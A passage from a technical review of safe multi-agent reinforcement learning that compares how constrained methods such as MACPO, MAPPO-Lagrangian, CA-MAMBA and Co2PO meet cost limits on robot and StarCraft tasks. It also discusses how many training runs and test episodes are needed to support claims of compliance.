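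CA-MAMBA had a similar result on *8m* for a different reason. Its mean cost was 5.03 with a limit of 4, but 2.05 with a limit of zero, which was still over that limit but would have met the looser one. Its multiplier grows with the total excess over the limit, so the stricter limit raised the penalty faster. The win rate was also higher with the stricter limit, 95% compared with 69%.

### Co2PO on speed limits and shared spaces

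*Co2PO* tests a method of the same name that combines a learned penalty with warnings between agents. Each agent predicts its risk of incurring a cost soon and, if the risk is high enough, posts a short message on a shared "blackboard". The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned signal of its intent and a flag for whether it will yield. The other agents read the messages most relevant to their situation before they act.

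The experiments used a cost limit of 25, three million interactions and three runs per method. These are the mean costs in the final evaluation on the speed-limited robots:

| Task | MAPPO (cost-blind) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 667 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 15.2 |
| HalfCheetah, six agents | 806 | 25.3 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Ant, two agents | 286 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 13.8 |
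| Ant, four agents | 342 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| Mean of the four tasks | 525 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 12.3 |

Co2PO's final cost was between 35% and 61% of the limit on every task, but it had far exceeded the limit at earlier checkpoints. Its final reward was 4% to 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's on three of the tasks and 28% higher on the two-agent Ant. MACPO exceeded the limit on one task, the six-agent HalfCheetah, which its mean of 6.9 does not show.

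Risk prediction appears essential to Co2PO's compliance with the cost limit on the four-agent Ant. When agents were not trained to predict costs, final cost rose from 11.3 to 28.2. Removing the blackboard mainly lowered reward, and costs stayed within the limit.

In the hyperparameter list, agents predict costs up to eight steps ahead, but the mean cost of 12.30 matches the paper's results for three steps. With eight steps, the mean was 9.42. Both are well within the limit, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion about compliance on these tasks.

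In the MultiGoal tasks, where separate robots share a space with hazards, the paper's appendix reports zero cost for every method on level 0, including methods that ignore cost. On levels 1 and 2, no method had a mean cost within the budget of 25 at any checkpoint. The main text says that no method met the budget in any MultiGoal setting, which is wrong for level 0 and conflicts with the same section's reported rewards for policies that did meet it.

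| Task | MAPPO (cost-blind) | HAPPO (cost-blind) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoal level 1 | 78.2 | 47.4 | 76.5 | 56.3 | 78.8 |
| MultiGoal level 2 | 83.5 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 76.3 | 71.3 |

The constrained methods did not consistently have lower costs than the methods that ignore cost. On level 1, HAPPO, which ignores cost, had both the lowest cost and the highest reward. MACPO's final reward was slightly below zero on both levels while its cost was far above the limit, so excessive caution can't explain its results. Three million interactions may have been too few to learn these tasks, so the results do not show that the limit is impossible to meet.

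### How the results compare with 2023

Ji and colleagues published the first multi-agent results for these speed limits in 2023. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit of 25 on all seven tasks in their table, with a cost of 21 on the humanoid robot and 0.5 or less on the other six tasks. MACPO exceeded the limit on four tasks, with costs of about 26 on the Hopper, 30 on the Walker2d, 32 on the two-agent HalfCheetah and 33 on the humanoid.

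The paper's table shows average costs above the limit on speed tasks for MACPO and in several single-agent results, including one method whose cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit. The text nevertheless says that all the constrained algorithms kept average cost within the limit on these tasks.

Three of the tasks also appear in both 2026 studies:

| Task | Method | Ji and colleagues, 2023 | *Co2PO*, 3 million interactions | Shmueli and Shperberg, 10 million interactions |
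|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | MACPO | 3.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Ant, four agents | MACPO | 0.3 | 1.5 | 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | MACPO | 32 | 0.5 | 22.0 |
| Ant, two agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Under 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ant, four agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Under 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Across the three studies, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost is consistently low but MACPO's varies widely, even though all three used SafePO. Some of the variation probably comes from the amount of training, since the robots trained with MACPO in *Co2PO* were still slow after three million interactions. The studies also measured cost in different kinds of episode. A single MACPO result on one of these tasks is therefore a poor predictor of whether another MACPO run will meet the limit.

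### Dividing a shared cost among agents

SafeDiSTL, Zheng and colleagues' method, divides a shared cost among agents according to their influence on the violation. It does so in four steps:

1. At each step, the algorithm measures how far the team is from satisfying the safety rule. If a payload must stay 2 centimetres from an obstacle and is only 1 centimetre away, the violation is 1 centimetre.
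2. The team incurs a cost only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. If the violations at four successive steps are 1, 3, 2 and 4 centimetres, the costs are 1, 2, 0 and 1. They add up to 4, the worst violation of the episode.
3. The algorithm uses the simulator's derivatives to calculate how much a small change in each agent's action at that step would have affected safety over the whole episode. This is the agent's *sensitivity*.
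4. It divides the cost in proportion to the sensitivities. Suppose the cost is 2 and three agents have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1. Their costs are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6, which still average 2.

Each agent then learns from the team's reward and its own share of the cost. The Lagrange multiplier still depends on the team's full cost, so dividing the cost does not change the limit.

The sensitivities measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. A robot whose push could easily have changed the outcome may get a large share of the cost even if it was pushing the payload away from the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation.

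SafeDiSTL was tested on two tasks in which a team must reach a goal. In transport, three agents push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In navigation, four agents pass through two gaps between obstacles while staying close enough together to communicate. Each method was run six times. The first number in each cell is the percentage of test episodes with any violation, and the second is the *safe-success rate*, the percentage of test episodes in which the team reached the goal without a violation.

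| Task | MAPPO (cost-blind) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 90 / 8.8 | 91 / 0.0 | 67 / 7.0 | 18 / 35.6 |
| Transport, two obstacles | 96 / 2.5 | 92 / 0.0 | 77 / 4.5 | 45 / 16.2 |
| Transport, three obstacles | 97 / 1.0 | 93 / 0.0 | 79 / 2.2 | 83 / 3.5 |
| Navigation | 99 / 0.8 | 69 / 4.4 | 43 / 32.8 | 45 / 43.9 |

SafeDiSTL had the highest safe-success rate on every task, but with three obstacles it violated the rule in 83% of episodes, slightly more than MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its violation rate in navigation was also slightly higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, so its advantage there came from reaching the goal more often.

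These percentages apply a stricter standard than a limit on expected cost, because one brief violation is enough for an episode to count.

The comparison with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian does not isolate the effect of dividing the cost. Unlike SafeDiSTL, those methods incur a cost at every unsafe step, not only when the violation gets worse, and train a separate network for each agent rather than one shared by all. Zheng and colleagues therefore also trained versions of SafeDiSTL that split the cost equally.

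With one obstacle, the best of these versions satisfied the rule in 75% of episodes, close to SafeDiSTL's 82%, but reached the goal safely in only 5.6%. With three obstacles, it satisfied the rule in 71% of episodes, against SafeDiSTL's 17%, but almost never reached the goal. Dividing the cost by influence made the transport teams more capable, but less safe on the hardest version of the task.

The benefit did not extend to a third task, in which six agents control how many vehicles enter a city centre that must not hold more than about 8,786. All three constrained methods exceeded this limit for less than 1% as long as MAPPO did, and MACPO never exceeded it. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But a version of SafeDiSTL that split the cost equally completed 79%, with only slightly more time above the limit. Dividing the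 cost unequally therefore can't be why SafeDiSTL completed more trips than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

### Meeting a limit by doing nothing useful

Casualties in StarCraft are rare, while a robot can break a speed rule at every step. Zero-casualty limits might be so hard to meet because rare costs give agents less feedback. Another possible reason is that a StarCraft team incurs the maximum cost if it avoids combat, whereas a robot can avoid speeding by standing still.

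Shmueli and Shperberg's second StarCraft cost helps to distinguish between these explanations. It applies when allied units move too close together, so a team can incur it at every step but incurs none by standing still. They tested this cost on ten maps with a limit of zero and trained MACPO for one million interactions.

MACPO had a mean collision cost of 0.00 on four maps, but its teams won no battles on three of them and only 11% on the fourth. On *3s_vs_3z*, MACPO met the collision limit and lost every battle. CA-MAMBA won 97% of its battles there but narrowly missed the limit, with a mean cost of 0.02. Ranking the methods only by whether they met the limit would put MACPO first on this map.

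The navigation task has a similar trade-off. One version of SafeDiSTL with equal shares and a cost at every unsafe step kept the agents connected in 90% of episodes, but all four agents reached the destination in 13%. With SafeDiSTL's unequal shares, the agents stayed connected in 55% of episodes and reached the destination in 72%.

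## Does cost in training match cost in evaluation?

Cost in training does not reliably match cost in evaluation. Some constrained methods exceed the cost limit for long stretches of training but meet it in the final measurement. A policy that meets the limit under its training conditions may exceed it when those conditions change, for example when the team grows.

### Why the two figures differ

Agents usually act with some randomness in training, while evaluations such as those in *Co2PO* use deterministic actions. Suppose that without randomness the two-agent Ant runs at a steady 2.45 metres per second, just below its speed threshold of 2.522. If random actions make its speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, it exceeds the threshold in about 7.5% of steps. Its cost is about 75 per episode in training and zero in evaluation.

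Randomness can also lower the cost. An Ant moving at a steady 2.55 metres per second exceeds the speed threshold at every step, but the same random variation takes it below the threshold in about 29% of steps. A learned penalty responds to the cost of training episodes, so it controls the cost of the random policy. Researchers who plan to deploy the policy without randomness also need to measure its cost without randomness.

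Training cost also mixes results from several policies. Each of CA-MAMBA's four parallel workers uses the policy it received when its previous episode ended. By the time a worker finishes an episode, the other three have usually each triggered an update, so the cost it reports comes from a policy about three updates old. No one measures the cost of the policy produced by the last update.

This delay probably matters little for the two-agent Ant. Its mean cost rose by 46 between 500,000 and 700,000 interactions, which is about 200 episodes, or 0.23 per episode. At that rate, three updates would typically change the cost by less than 1, though a single bad update could cause a larger jump.

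A separate evaluation avoids both problems. In *CRAX*, a set of single-agent safety tests, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for 500 million steps, froze it and averaged its cost over 128 evaluation episodes. They also recorded violations during training.

### Passing at the end after failing earlier

CA-MAMBA's mean costs show how much the verdict can depend on when training stops. The limit is 25 for all three robots.

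| Interactions | Ant, two agents | HalfCheetah, two agents | Ant, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| 500,000 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| 700,000 | 53.1 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| 800,000 | 82.9 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| 900,000 | 32.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 0.5 |

If Shmueli and Shperberg had stopped at 900,000 interactions, the two-agent Ant would not have met its cost limit, but the HalfCheetah would have. At 800,000, neither would have met its limit.

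The mean cost of 82.9 comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 72.0, so at least one run must have averaged about 124 or more. That is five times the limit and equivalent to more than six seconds of speeding in a 50-second episode.

Between 800,000 and 1,000,000 interactions, the two-agent Ant's cost fell by 79% while its reward rose slightly, from 1,794 to 1,836, so the fall in cost did not come from a loss of ability. The last row is a fair description of the final policy, but not of the training that produced it.

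The four-agent Ant's perfect record is weak evidence that the method can enforce a limit. Cost never reached 25, so the multiplier never rose above zero and the agents in effect trained without a penalty.

### Adding up the excess

To measure violations over a whole training run, Shmueli and Shperberg use the *cumulative excess cost*:

E = sum over all training episodes of max(0, C − d),

where C is the episode cost and d is the limit. Episodes within the limit add nothing, so they cannot cancel out violations. For example, four episodes with costs of 0, 60, 0 and 30 have a mean of 22.5, which is within a limit of 25. Their cumulative excess is 35 + 5 = 40.

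Shmueli and Shperberg put CA-MAMBA's total cost from speeding on the two-agent Ant at roughly 23,000 over its first million interactions. A million interactions is about 1,000 full-length episodes, so the average training episode had a cost of about 23. CA-MAMBA therefore met the limit on average over training, which is the kind of compliance that the multiplier's guarantee covers. Yet roughly 14,500 of the total, or nearly two-thirds, was above the cost limit for the episode in which it occurred.

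Over the same number of interactions, MACPO had near-zero excess cost, but its reward was only 268, compared with CA-MAMBA's 1,836. Over ten million interactions, MACPO's total cost reached about 93,000, four times CA-MAMBA's, and its final reward was still only 798.

Which method trained more safely depends on the kind of harm. If every speeding step wears down a motor, CA-MAMBA produced a better runner with a quarter of the wear. If the rule is that no episode may exceed a cost of 25, MACPO did better over the first million interactions, but its excess over the full ten million has not been published. Shmueli and Shperberg similarly conclude that CA-MAMBA reduces the cost of reaching a good policy without making each interaction safer.

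Cumulative excess does not show how many episodes exceeded the limit. With a limit of 25, one episode with a cost of 525 has the same excess as 100 episodes with a cost of 30. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore also define a violation count, the number of training episodes above the limit, and suggest reporting both for StarCraft, where a team cannot undo a casualty.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on cumulative violation for a learned penalty. With a suitable step size, the total violation over K episodes grows at most in proportion to √K, so the average violation per episode would shrink towards zero as K increases.

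The √K result cannot hold for every learned penalty. In the earlier example of an Ant with a slow and a fast policy, the multiplier brings back the fast policy in one update out of eight, whatever the step size. Each time this happens, the total excess rises by 35, so it grows in proportion to K. The √K result must rely on assumptions that rule out such switching, and the paper gives only a proof sketch, based on how the multiplier converges.

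### Do early violations lead to better policies?

Co2PO's training costs were much higher than those of the other constrained methods. Its designers report the *peak cost*, the highest mean evaluation cost at any checkpoint, and the reward over the first million interactions. Both figures are averages over the four speed-limited tasks, which have a cost limit of 25.

| Method | Peak cost | Early reward |
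|---|---|---|
| Co2PO | 231 | 1,221 |
| MACPO | 79 | 622 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 881 |
| MAPPO (cost-blind) | 855 | 1,023 |
| HAPPO (cost-blind) | 792 | 1,124 |

*Co2PO* presents the violations as a deliberate trade-off in which agents allowed to break the limit early can explore more and find rewarding behaviour sooner, and the penalty then lowers their cost before deployment. Co2PO learned faster than the other constrained methods, and its final policies met the limit on these tasks.

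The published figures for the size of the violations are inconsistent. In the paper's appendix, Co2PO's peaks on the four tasks are 133, 133, 126 and 154, which average 137, not 231. MACPO's peaks average 7.5, and only one task exceeds the limit. Co2PO's average peak is five to nine times the limit, depending on which figure is used, but it is unclear whether MACPO had large violations at all.

The violations also continued beyond early training. The appendix lists a "time to feasible" for each method. This is probably the point after which cost stays within the limit, because the appendix gives no time for MAPPO, which had some checkpoints within the limit but did not stay there. Co2PO reached this point after 1.6 to 2.8 million of the 3 million interactions.

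On the two-agent Ant, it came at 2.8 million interactions, and the reported violation rate was 45%. That rate is probably the share of checkpoints above the limit. If so, and if the violations were continuous, they began at about 1.5 million interactions. As with CA-MAMBA, the violations started once the robot could run, and they lasted for about 19 hours of simulated running.

The experiments also do not show that the violations caused the faster learning. Co2PO's policy network used a learning rate of 0.0005, more than five times the 0.00009 used by MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO. HAPPO, the only other method with the higher rate, had the second-highest early reward. Being free to break the limit was not enough by itself to match Co2PO's learning speed, because MAPPO was free to break it throughout and learned more slowly.

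Other results are mixed on whether a lenient early penalty helps. In Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, HalfCheetah agents earned at least as much reward when the penalty was strong from the start, but StarCraft teams stopped fighting when it was too strong. Early leniency may therefore help mainly where agents have to go through failures that incur cost to learn the task. A direct test would be to train Co2PO with several starting penalties and change nothing else.

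If allowing violations during training does produce a better final policy, it makes sense in a simulator, where a violation wastes only computing time. A designer who will use only the final policy has no reason to prefer a method that stays within its cost limits during training but ends with a worse policy. This assumes the simulator is accurate enough for the final policy's low cost to carry over to the real system.

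When a policy trains on real equipment, its violations happen on a physical robot. At the peak cost of 231, the Ant speeds for more than 11 of its 50 seconds. If the cost counted collisions instead, the robots might break before they learned the better policy. *Co2PO* acknowledges that its peak violations may be unacceptable in some real systems. The same concern applies to a policy that learns in simulation and then continues to learn on a robot, since any violations in the second stage happen on the robot itself.

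### Keeping training safe by construction

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents HMM, a method intended to keep agents safe at every step of training and execution. A learned planner gives each agent a nearby target every few steps. A fixed controller moves the agent toward that target and adjusts its motion to keep a safe distance from the nearest agents and obstacles.

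That distance includes a braking allowance, v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the available deceleration. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the allowance is 1 metre. For two agents, a includes the deceleration available to both, so the allowance depends on the other agent braking too.

The controller is not learned, so its guarantee does not change during training. An untrained planner may choose poor targets, but the controller still keeps the agents apart. The guarantee requires a known model of how the agents move and other assumptions that Guo and colleagues describe as mild. They report safety rates slightly below 100% in simulation.

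### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers can save many checkpoints and deploy the best one that meets the cost limit instead of the last policy. *Co2PO*'s *feasible return*, for example, is the highest mean reward among checkpoints whose mean evaluation cost was within the limit.

Comparing methods by feasible return instead of final reward can change the result considerably. On the two-agent Ant, Co2PO's final reward was 28% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's (1,330 against 1,038), but its feasible return was 8% higher (1,418 against 1,315). The gap narrowed because feasible return is taken from the best compliant checkpoint, and MAPPO-Lagrangian's best compliant checkpoint was much better than its last one.

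The score becomes biased when the same episodes both select the checkpoint and supply its result. Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints and each has an expected cost of 30, so none is feasible. Episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, and each evaluation has ten episodes. The measured mean then has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6.3, so a checkpoint has about a 21% chance of a measured mean at or below 25. If the measurements are independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint passes is

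1 − 0.79²⁰ ≈ 99%.

The method would almost certainly be credited with a feasible return although it never produced a feasible policy. About four checkpoints would meet the cost limit by luck, and the score would tend to come from one that also had lucky rewards. More frequent evaluation makes this worse because each extra checkpoint is another chance to meet the limit by luck.

Researchers can fix this by choosing the checkpoint with one set of episodes and then testing it on new ones, with new starting positions and random draws. In the example, a selected checkpoint with an expected cost of 30 would have a 0.6% chance of passing a fresh test of 100 episodes. Researchers should report only the reward and cost from the fresh test.

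Researchers also have to accept the test result. If the checkpoint fails and they try others on the same test episodes, they are using those episodes for selection, and the bias returns. The same happens if they choose a learning rate or multiplier step size by its test results.

*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) calculates its violation rate over 100 held-out episodes by default. *Co2PO* does not describe a separate test for the checkpoints used to report its feasible returns. Its final costs are less exposed to checkpoint selection bias because the researchers decided in advance to always use the last checkpoint.

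### Cost inside a learned simulator

Fresh episodes test a policy under the same conditions as before. They cannot show what happens when the conditions change, and CA-MAMBA faces such a change throughout training, because its agents learn inside a world model and act in the real environment. (Here the "real" environment is itself a simulated robot or a StarCraft battle.)

Shmueli and Shperberg compared imagined and real cost over windows of 14 steps, the length of CA-MAMBA's imagined episodes. The model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. With the learned multiplier, its predictions were 33% too low on the StarCraft map 8m and 35% too low on HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25. If a 35% gap held for a whole episode, a policy with an imagined cost of 25 would have a real cost of about 38.

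The HalfCheetah figure is uncertain. In its three runs, the model missed 68%, 23% and 4% of the real cost.

Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the gap is exactly the discounted sum, over the imagined steps, of two kinds of error. The model may assign the wrong cost to the current step, or it may predict the wrong next situation and so get the later costs wrong. On 8m, the model's error in the cost of each step was under 1% of real cost. Its predictions of the next situation were consistently too optimistic, which suggests that it registered casualties when they occurred but predicted that the next would come later than it did.

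A designer might hope to correct for this with a safety margin. With CA-MAMBA's settings, the theory gives a margin of

13.1 × (cost error) + 83.2 × (largest cost per step) × (prediction error),

where the prediction error is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any event at the next step, averaged over the situations the team meets. For the HalfCheetah, a limit of 25 speeding steps per episode is equivalent to about 0.33 per window. A prediction error of just 0.004 would use up all of that. From the training records, Shmueli and Shperberg could establish only that the error was at most about 0.73 per agent, so the formula cannot certify any useful limit.

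CA-MAMBA avoids part of the problem by setting its multiplier from the cost of real episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg also tried setting it from imagined cost on HalfCheetah, with a limit of 25. Mean cost ended at 87.0 and only one of three runs met the limit, whereas with real cost the mean was 16.6 and three runs met it. The costs of the three imagined-cost runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 75.0, but one would expect a higher mean when the penalty depends on a cost that is too low.

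### Acting without messages

CA-MAMBA's agents normally send each other their previous action and part of their learned summary of the situation. A team that relies on these messages may behave differently if the connection fails. In the runs without messages, agents still trained with messages in imagined episodes but acted without them in every real episode.

The effect on cost was inconsistent. The HalfCheetah's final mean cost rose from 16.6 to 64.4, while its reward fell from 2,527 to 982. The two-agent Ant ended at almost the same cost with or without messages. At 800,000 interactions, its mean cost was only 1.3 without messages, compared with 82.9 with them, but it was also running more slowly without them, with a reward of 1,221 instead of 1,794. The four-agent Ant ended at a cost of 0.5 in both cases.

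These runs are a milder test than a radio failure after deployment. The agents acted without messages throughout training, so the multiplier could respond to the resulting cost and the world model could learn from those episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg did not test a team that always acted with messages in training and lost them after deployment, when it would have no chance to adjust.

### More agents than in training

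In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained a small team and then ran its policy on much larger teams. Their method, SS-MARL, combines a MACPO-style update with a graph neural network, which lets an agent process any number of neighbours with the same weights. Each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding, and every collision has a cost of 1.

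Three agents trained with a limit of 1 collision per agent in a 100-step episode. Over 100 tests, the team's mean cost was 2.06. This is probably the total for the team, because the rewards in the same table are team totals. If so, the agents averaged about 0.7 collisions each, and the team met its limit when evaluated under its training conditions.

Du and colleagues then used the same policy, without further training, for teams of up to 96 agents. Every agent reached its goal in more than 90% of the tests with 96 agents, and there were fewer than 5 collisions per agent. This is impressive navigation, but it doesn't show that the larger team met the cost limit. The episodes were twice as long, so a limit of 1 collision per 100 steps would allow 2 per agent, and a figure below 5 could be more than twice that.

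The larger teams may not have been more crowded either. In the main experiments, the area of the simulated world grows in proportion to the number of agents, so each agent has about as much space in a team of 96 as in a team of three. If the large-team tests followed the same rule, they show that the policy can handle longer journeys and more encounters, but not that it would stay safe with 96 agents in the space meant for three.

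In a similar test, HMM was trained with three agents and three obstacles, then run with up to 21 of either. Safety rates stayed almost perfect. This is easier to explain than SS-MARL's result because HMM's fixed controller applies the same distance rule whatever the size of the team.

### Tests on physical robots

Du and colleagues also ran their policy on miniature vehicles with Mecanum wheels, which let them move in any direction without turning. They ran one navigation task with three vehicles and one with six, and neither had a collision.

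The set-up avoided some difficulties of a real deployment. A motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' true positions, so the policy did not depend on onboard sensors. The policy controlled a simplified simulated vehicle, and a conventional controller made each real vehicle follow the simulated path. The tests therefore show that the vehicles could track safe paths accurately. But they covered only two tasks and have no reported cost figure, so they are not enough to estimate how often the vehicles would exceed a limit of 1 collision.

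*ReCoDe* (2025) describes another demonstration, with Cambridge RoboMaster robots in a narrow corridor. In this method, agents learn constraints that guide a conventional controller. Motion capture again supplied the positions, and robots could exchange messages only within 1.5 metres of each other. The researchers adjusted the controller slightly for the real robots, which suggests that the simulated version did not transfer perfectly.

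The Crazyflie flights with Def-MARL are the more extensive hardware test. They covered 41 starting arrangements across the corridor and target tasks, and no drone was unsafe. Like the vehicle tests, they measured collisions after training. None of these experiments measured the cost a team would incur if it learned on the robots.

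## How many episodes and runs does a claim of compliance need?

The number depends on whether the claim is about one trained policy or the method that trained it. To show with 95% confidence that a policy exceeds its limit in at most 5% of episodes, researchers need at least 59 independent test episodes, all within the limit. To show with the same confidence that at most 5% of a method's training runs end over the limit, they need at least 59 independent runs, all ending within it. Most multi-agent results so far are based on three training runs.

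### One policy or the whole method

Someone about to deploy a particular Ant policy needs to know how much its cost varies between episodes, which they can measure by running more test episodes. Someone who plans to train a new Ant policy with the same method also needs to know how much the policies from different training runs vary, and measuring that requires more runs.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained one policy with each of four single-agent methods and tested each policy for 10,000 episodes. On a speed-limited Ant, the policy from PPO-Lagrangian, a learned-penalty method, had a cost above 100 in about 80% of episodes, while the policy from TRPO-Lagrangian, another learned-penalty method, never did. These results describe the two policies precisely, but a second training run of either method might have turned out differently. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026),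 a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, one run can support a measurement that many samples make precise, but not a claim that a method is stable across runs.

The reverse mistake is to treat agreement between runs as agreement between episodes. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) tests policies from five runs of each multi-agent method on the same 200 starting conditions, and some of its standard errors are zero. The paper points out that a zero means the five runs had the same average, and that individual episodes could still differ.

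Suppose the expected costs of policies from different runs have a standard deviation of σ_R, and the episodes of any one policy have a standard deviation of σ_E. With R runs and m test episodes per run, the standard error of the overall mean, its typical distance from the true value, is

√(σ_R²/R + σ_E²/(R × m)).

Adding more episodes shrinks only the second term. The table uses σ_R = 6 and σ_E = 42. The value of σ_E is the standard deviation across episodes for the earlier Ant example, in which the Ant speeds for 10 steps in most episodes and 150 in the rest.

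| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 1.3 |

Dividing 300 test episodes among 30 training runs gives a much better estimate of the method's average than dividing them among three. But training usually takes more compute than testing, which is why papers report only three runs.

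Whether a run met its cost limit is a yes-or-no verdict, and such verdicts need even more runs than averages do. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in grid worlds, calculates how many runs it would take to detect a difference between two methods in the share of runs that learn the task. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 93 runs, and detecting 5 points takes 369.

### Three runs close to the limit

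After ten million interactions, MACPO's three runs on the four-agent Ant had a mean cost of 23.6 and a standard deviation of 6.0, against a limit of 25. A *t-interval* shows how far the method's true average could be from that mean. Only an average above the limit matters here, so the useful figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

mean + t × (standard deviation / √number of runs) = 23.6 + 2.92 × 6.0/√3 ≈ 33.7

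The factor t accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. It is 6.31 for two runs, 2.92 for three and 1.83 for ten. Since 33.7 is well above 25, these runs do not show that MACPO's average run complies. They don't show that it fails either.

MAPPO-Lagrangian has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the two-agent Ant, which gives a bound of 1.9. Three runs are enough when the mean is this far below the limit and the runs vary this little, provided that the method's other runs would be similar.

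The same calculation gives mixed results for other means below 25 that Shmueli and Shperberg and *Co2PO* report:

| Method and task | Runs | Mean ± standard deviation | 95% upper bound | Average run shown to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO, two-agent Ant | 3 | 10.5 ± 1.7 | 13.4 | Yes |
| CA-MAMBA, two-agent HalfCheetah | 3 | 16.6 ± 2.0 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Co2PO, two-agent HalfCheetah | 3 | 15.2 ± 6.5 | 26.1 | No |
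| MACPO, two-agent HalfCheetah | 2 | 22.0 ± 4.2 | 40.8 | No |
| CA-MAMBA, two-agent Ant | 3 | 17.4 ± 15.1 | 42.9 | No |

Co2PO has a lower mean than CA-MAMBA on the HalfCheetah, but only CA-MAMBA's bound is within the limit.

If MACPO's mean and standard deviation on the four-agent Ant stayed the same, it would take 52 runs to bring the bound down to 25. Even that would be a statement about the average run. The corresponding bound for a single new run is wider, because it includes that run's own variation:

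23.6 + 2.92 × 6.0 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 43.8

### What the t-interval assumes

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that their costs are roughly normally distributed. Independence is plausible for CA-MAMBA because Shmueli and Shperberg found that their code never passed the seed to the random number generators. The runs are therefore separate samples, although nobody can reproduce them exactly.

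The assumption of normality is harder to defend, because cost cannot fall below zero and a run that goes wrong can cost hundreds. Suppose nine runs in ten end with a cost of about 5 and the tenth ends at 300. The true average is 34.5, which is over the limit of 25. But there is a 73% chance that three runs all end near 5, and the upper bound would then also be close to 5. A calculation that should be wrong 5% of the time would be wrong at least 73% of the time, and the error could not be detected from the three results alone.

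Tomilin and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their single-agent benchmark, where they trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 runs each. On two of the tasks, the 95% interval was narrower with three runs than with all 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. On average across tasks and across reward and cost, the interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three runs and 22% with five. For a mean cost of 20, the interval would be 12 to 28 with three runs and 15.6 to 24.4 with five. Adding more runs narrowed the interval less after that, and they settled on ten for their main results.

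Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. Under the normal assumption, MACPO's measured standard deviation of 6.0 is compatible with a true value from about 3 to 38. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports intervals over 100 test episodes per policy but makes no claims about variance between runs, on the grounds that eight runs are too few.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* often favors the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs and measures how much their mean varies. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it can't produce a cost higher than that of the worst observed run, so three runs are still too few.

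Another option is to count the runs that stay within the limit instead of averaging across runs. If all three runs are within the limit, the true share of runs that fail could still be as high as 63%. If all ten out of ten are, it could be as high as 26%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 runs per method and gives an interval for the chance that a new run succeeds, which is 92.9% to 100% when all 50 succeed.

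### An average that hides a failed run

CA-MAMBA's three HalfCheetah runs with an initial multiplier of 1 had a mean cost of 4.0 (standard deviation 6.1), below the limit of 5, but one of the runs exceeded the limit.

Costs can't be negative, so three runs can have a mean cost of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 6.1 only if one cost is about 11 and the other two add up to about 1. This means that no run had a cost near the mean. In one run the robot had more than twice the permitted cost, and in the other two it hardly ever sped. The parity-start runs at a limit of 25 have the same pattern, since their mean of 19.1 comes from one run at about 48 and two that average less than 5.

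It is less clear whether the failed runs produced bad policies, because the 5,000-interaction window behind each run's figure holds only about five episodes. A run average of 11 could come from five episodes with a cost of 11 each, or from one with a cost of 55 and four with a cost of zero. Those policies would need different fixes, and five episodes are too few to tell how often high-cost episodes occur.

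### Counting violations in test episodes

For one fixed policy, the simplest claim is about its violation rate. Suppose the Ant runs ten test episodes and none exceeds the cost limit of 25. If the policy's true violation rate were p, the chance of ten clean episodes would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 5% when p is about 26%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 26%. The bound would be about 3% with 100 clean episodes and 45% with five, as in CA-MAMBA's window.

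The same reasoning works when there are violations. If k of N episodes exceed the limit, the upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ (N choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k

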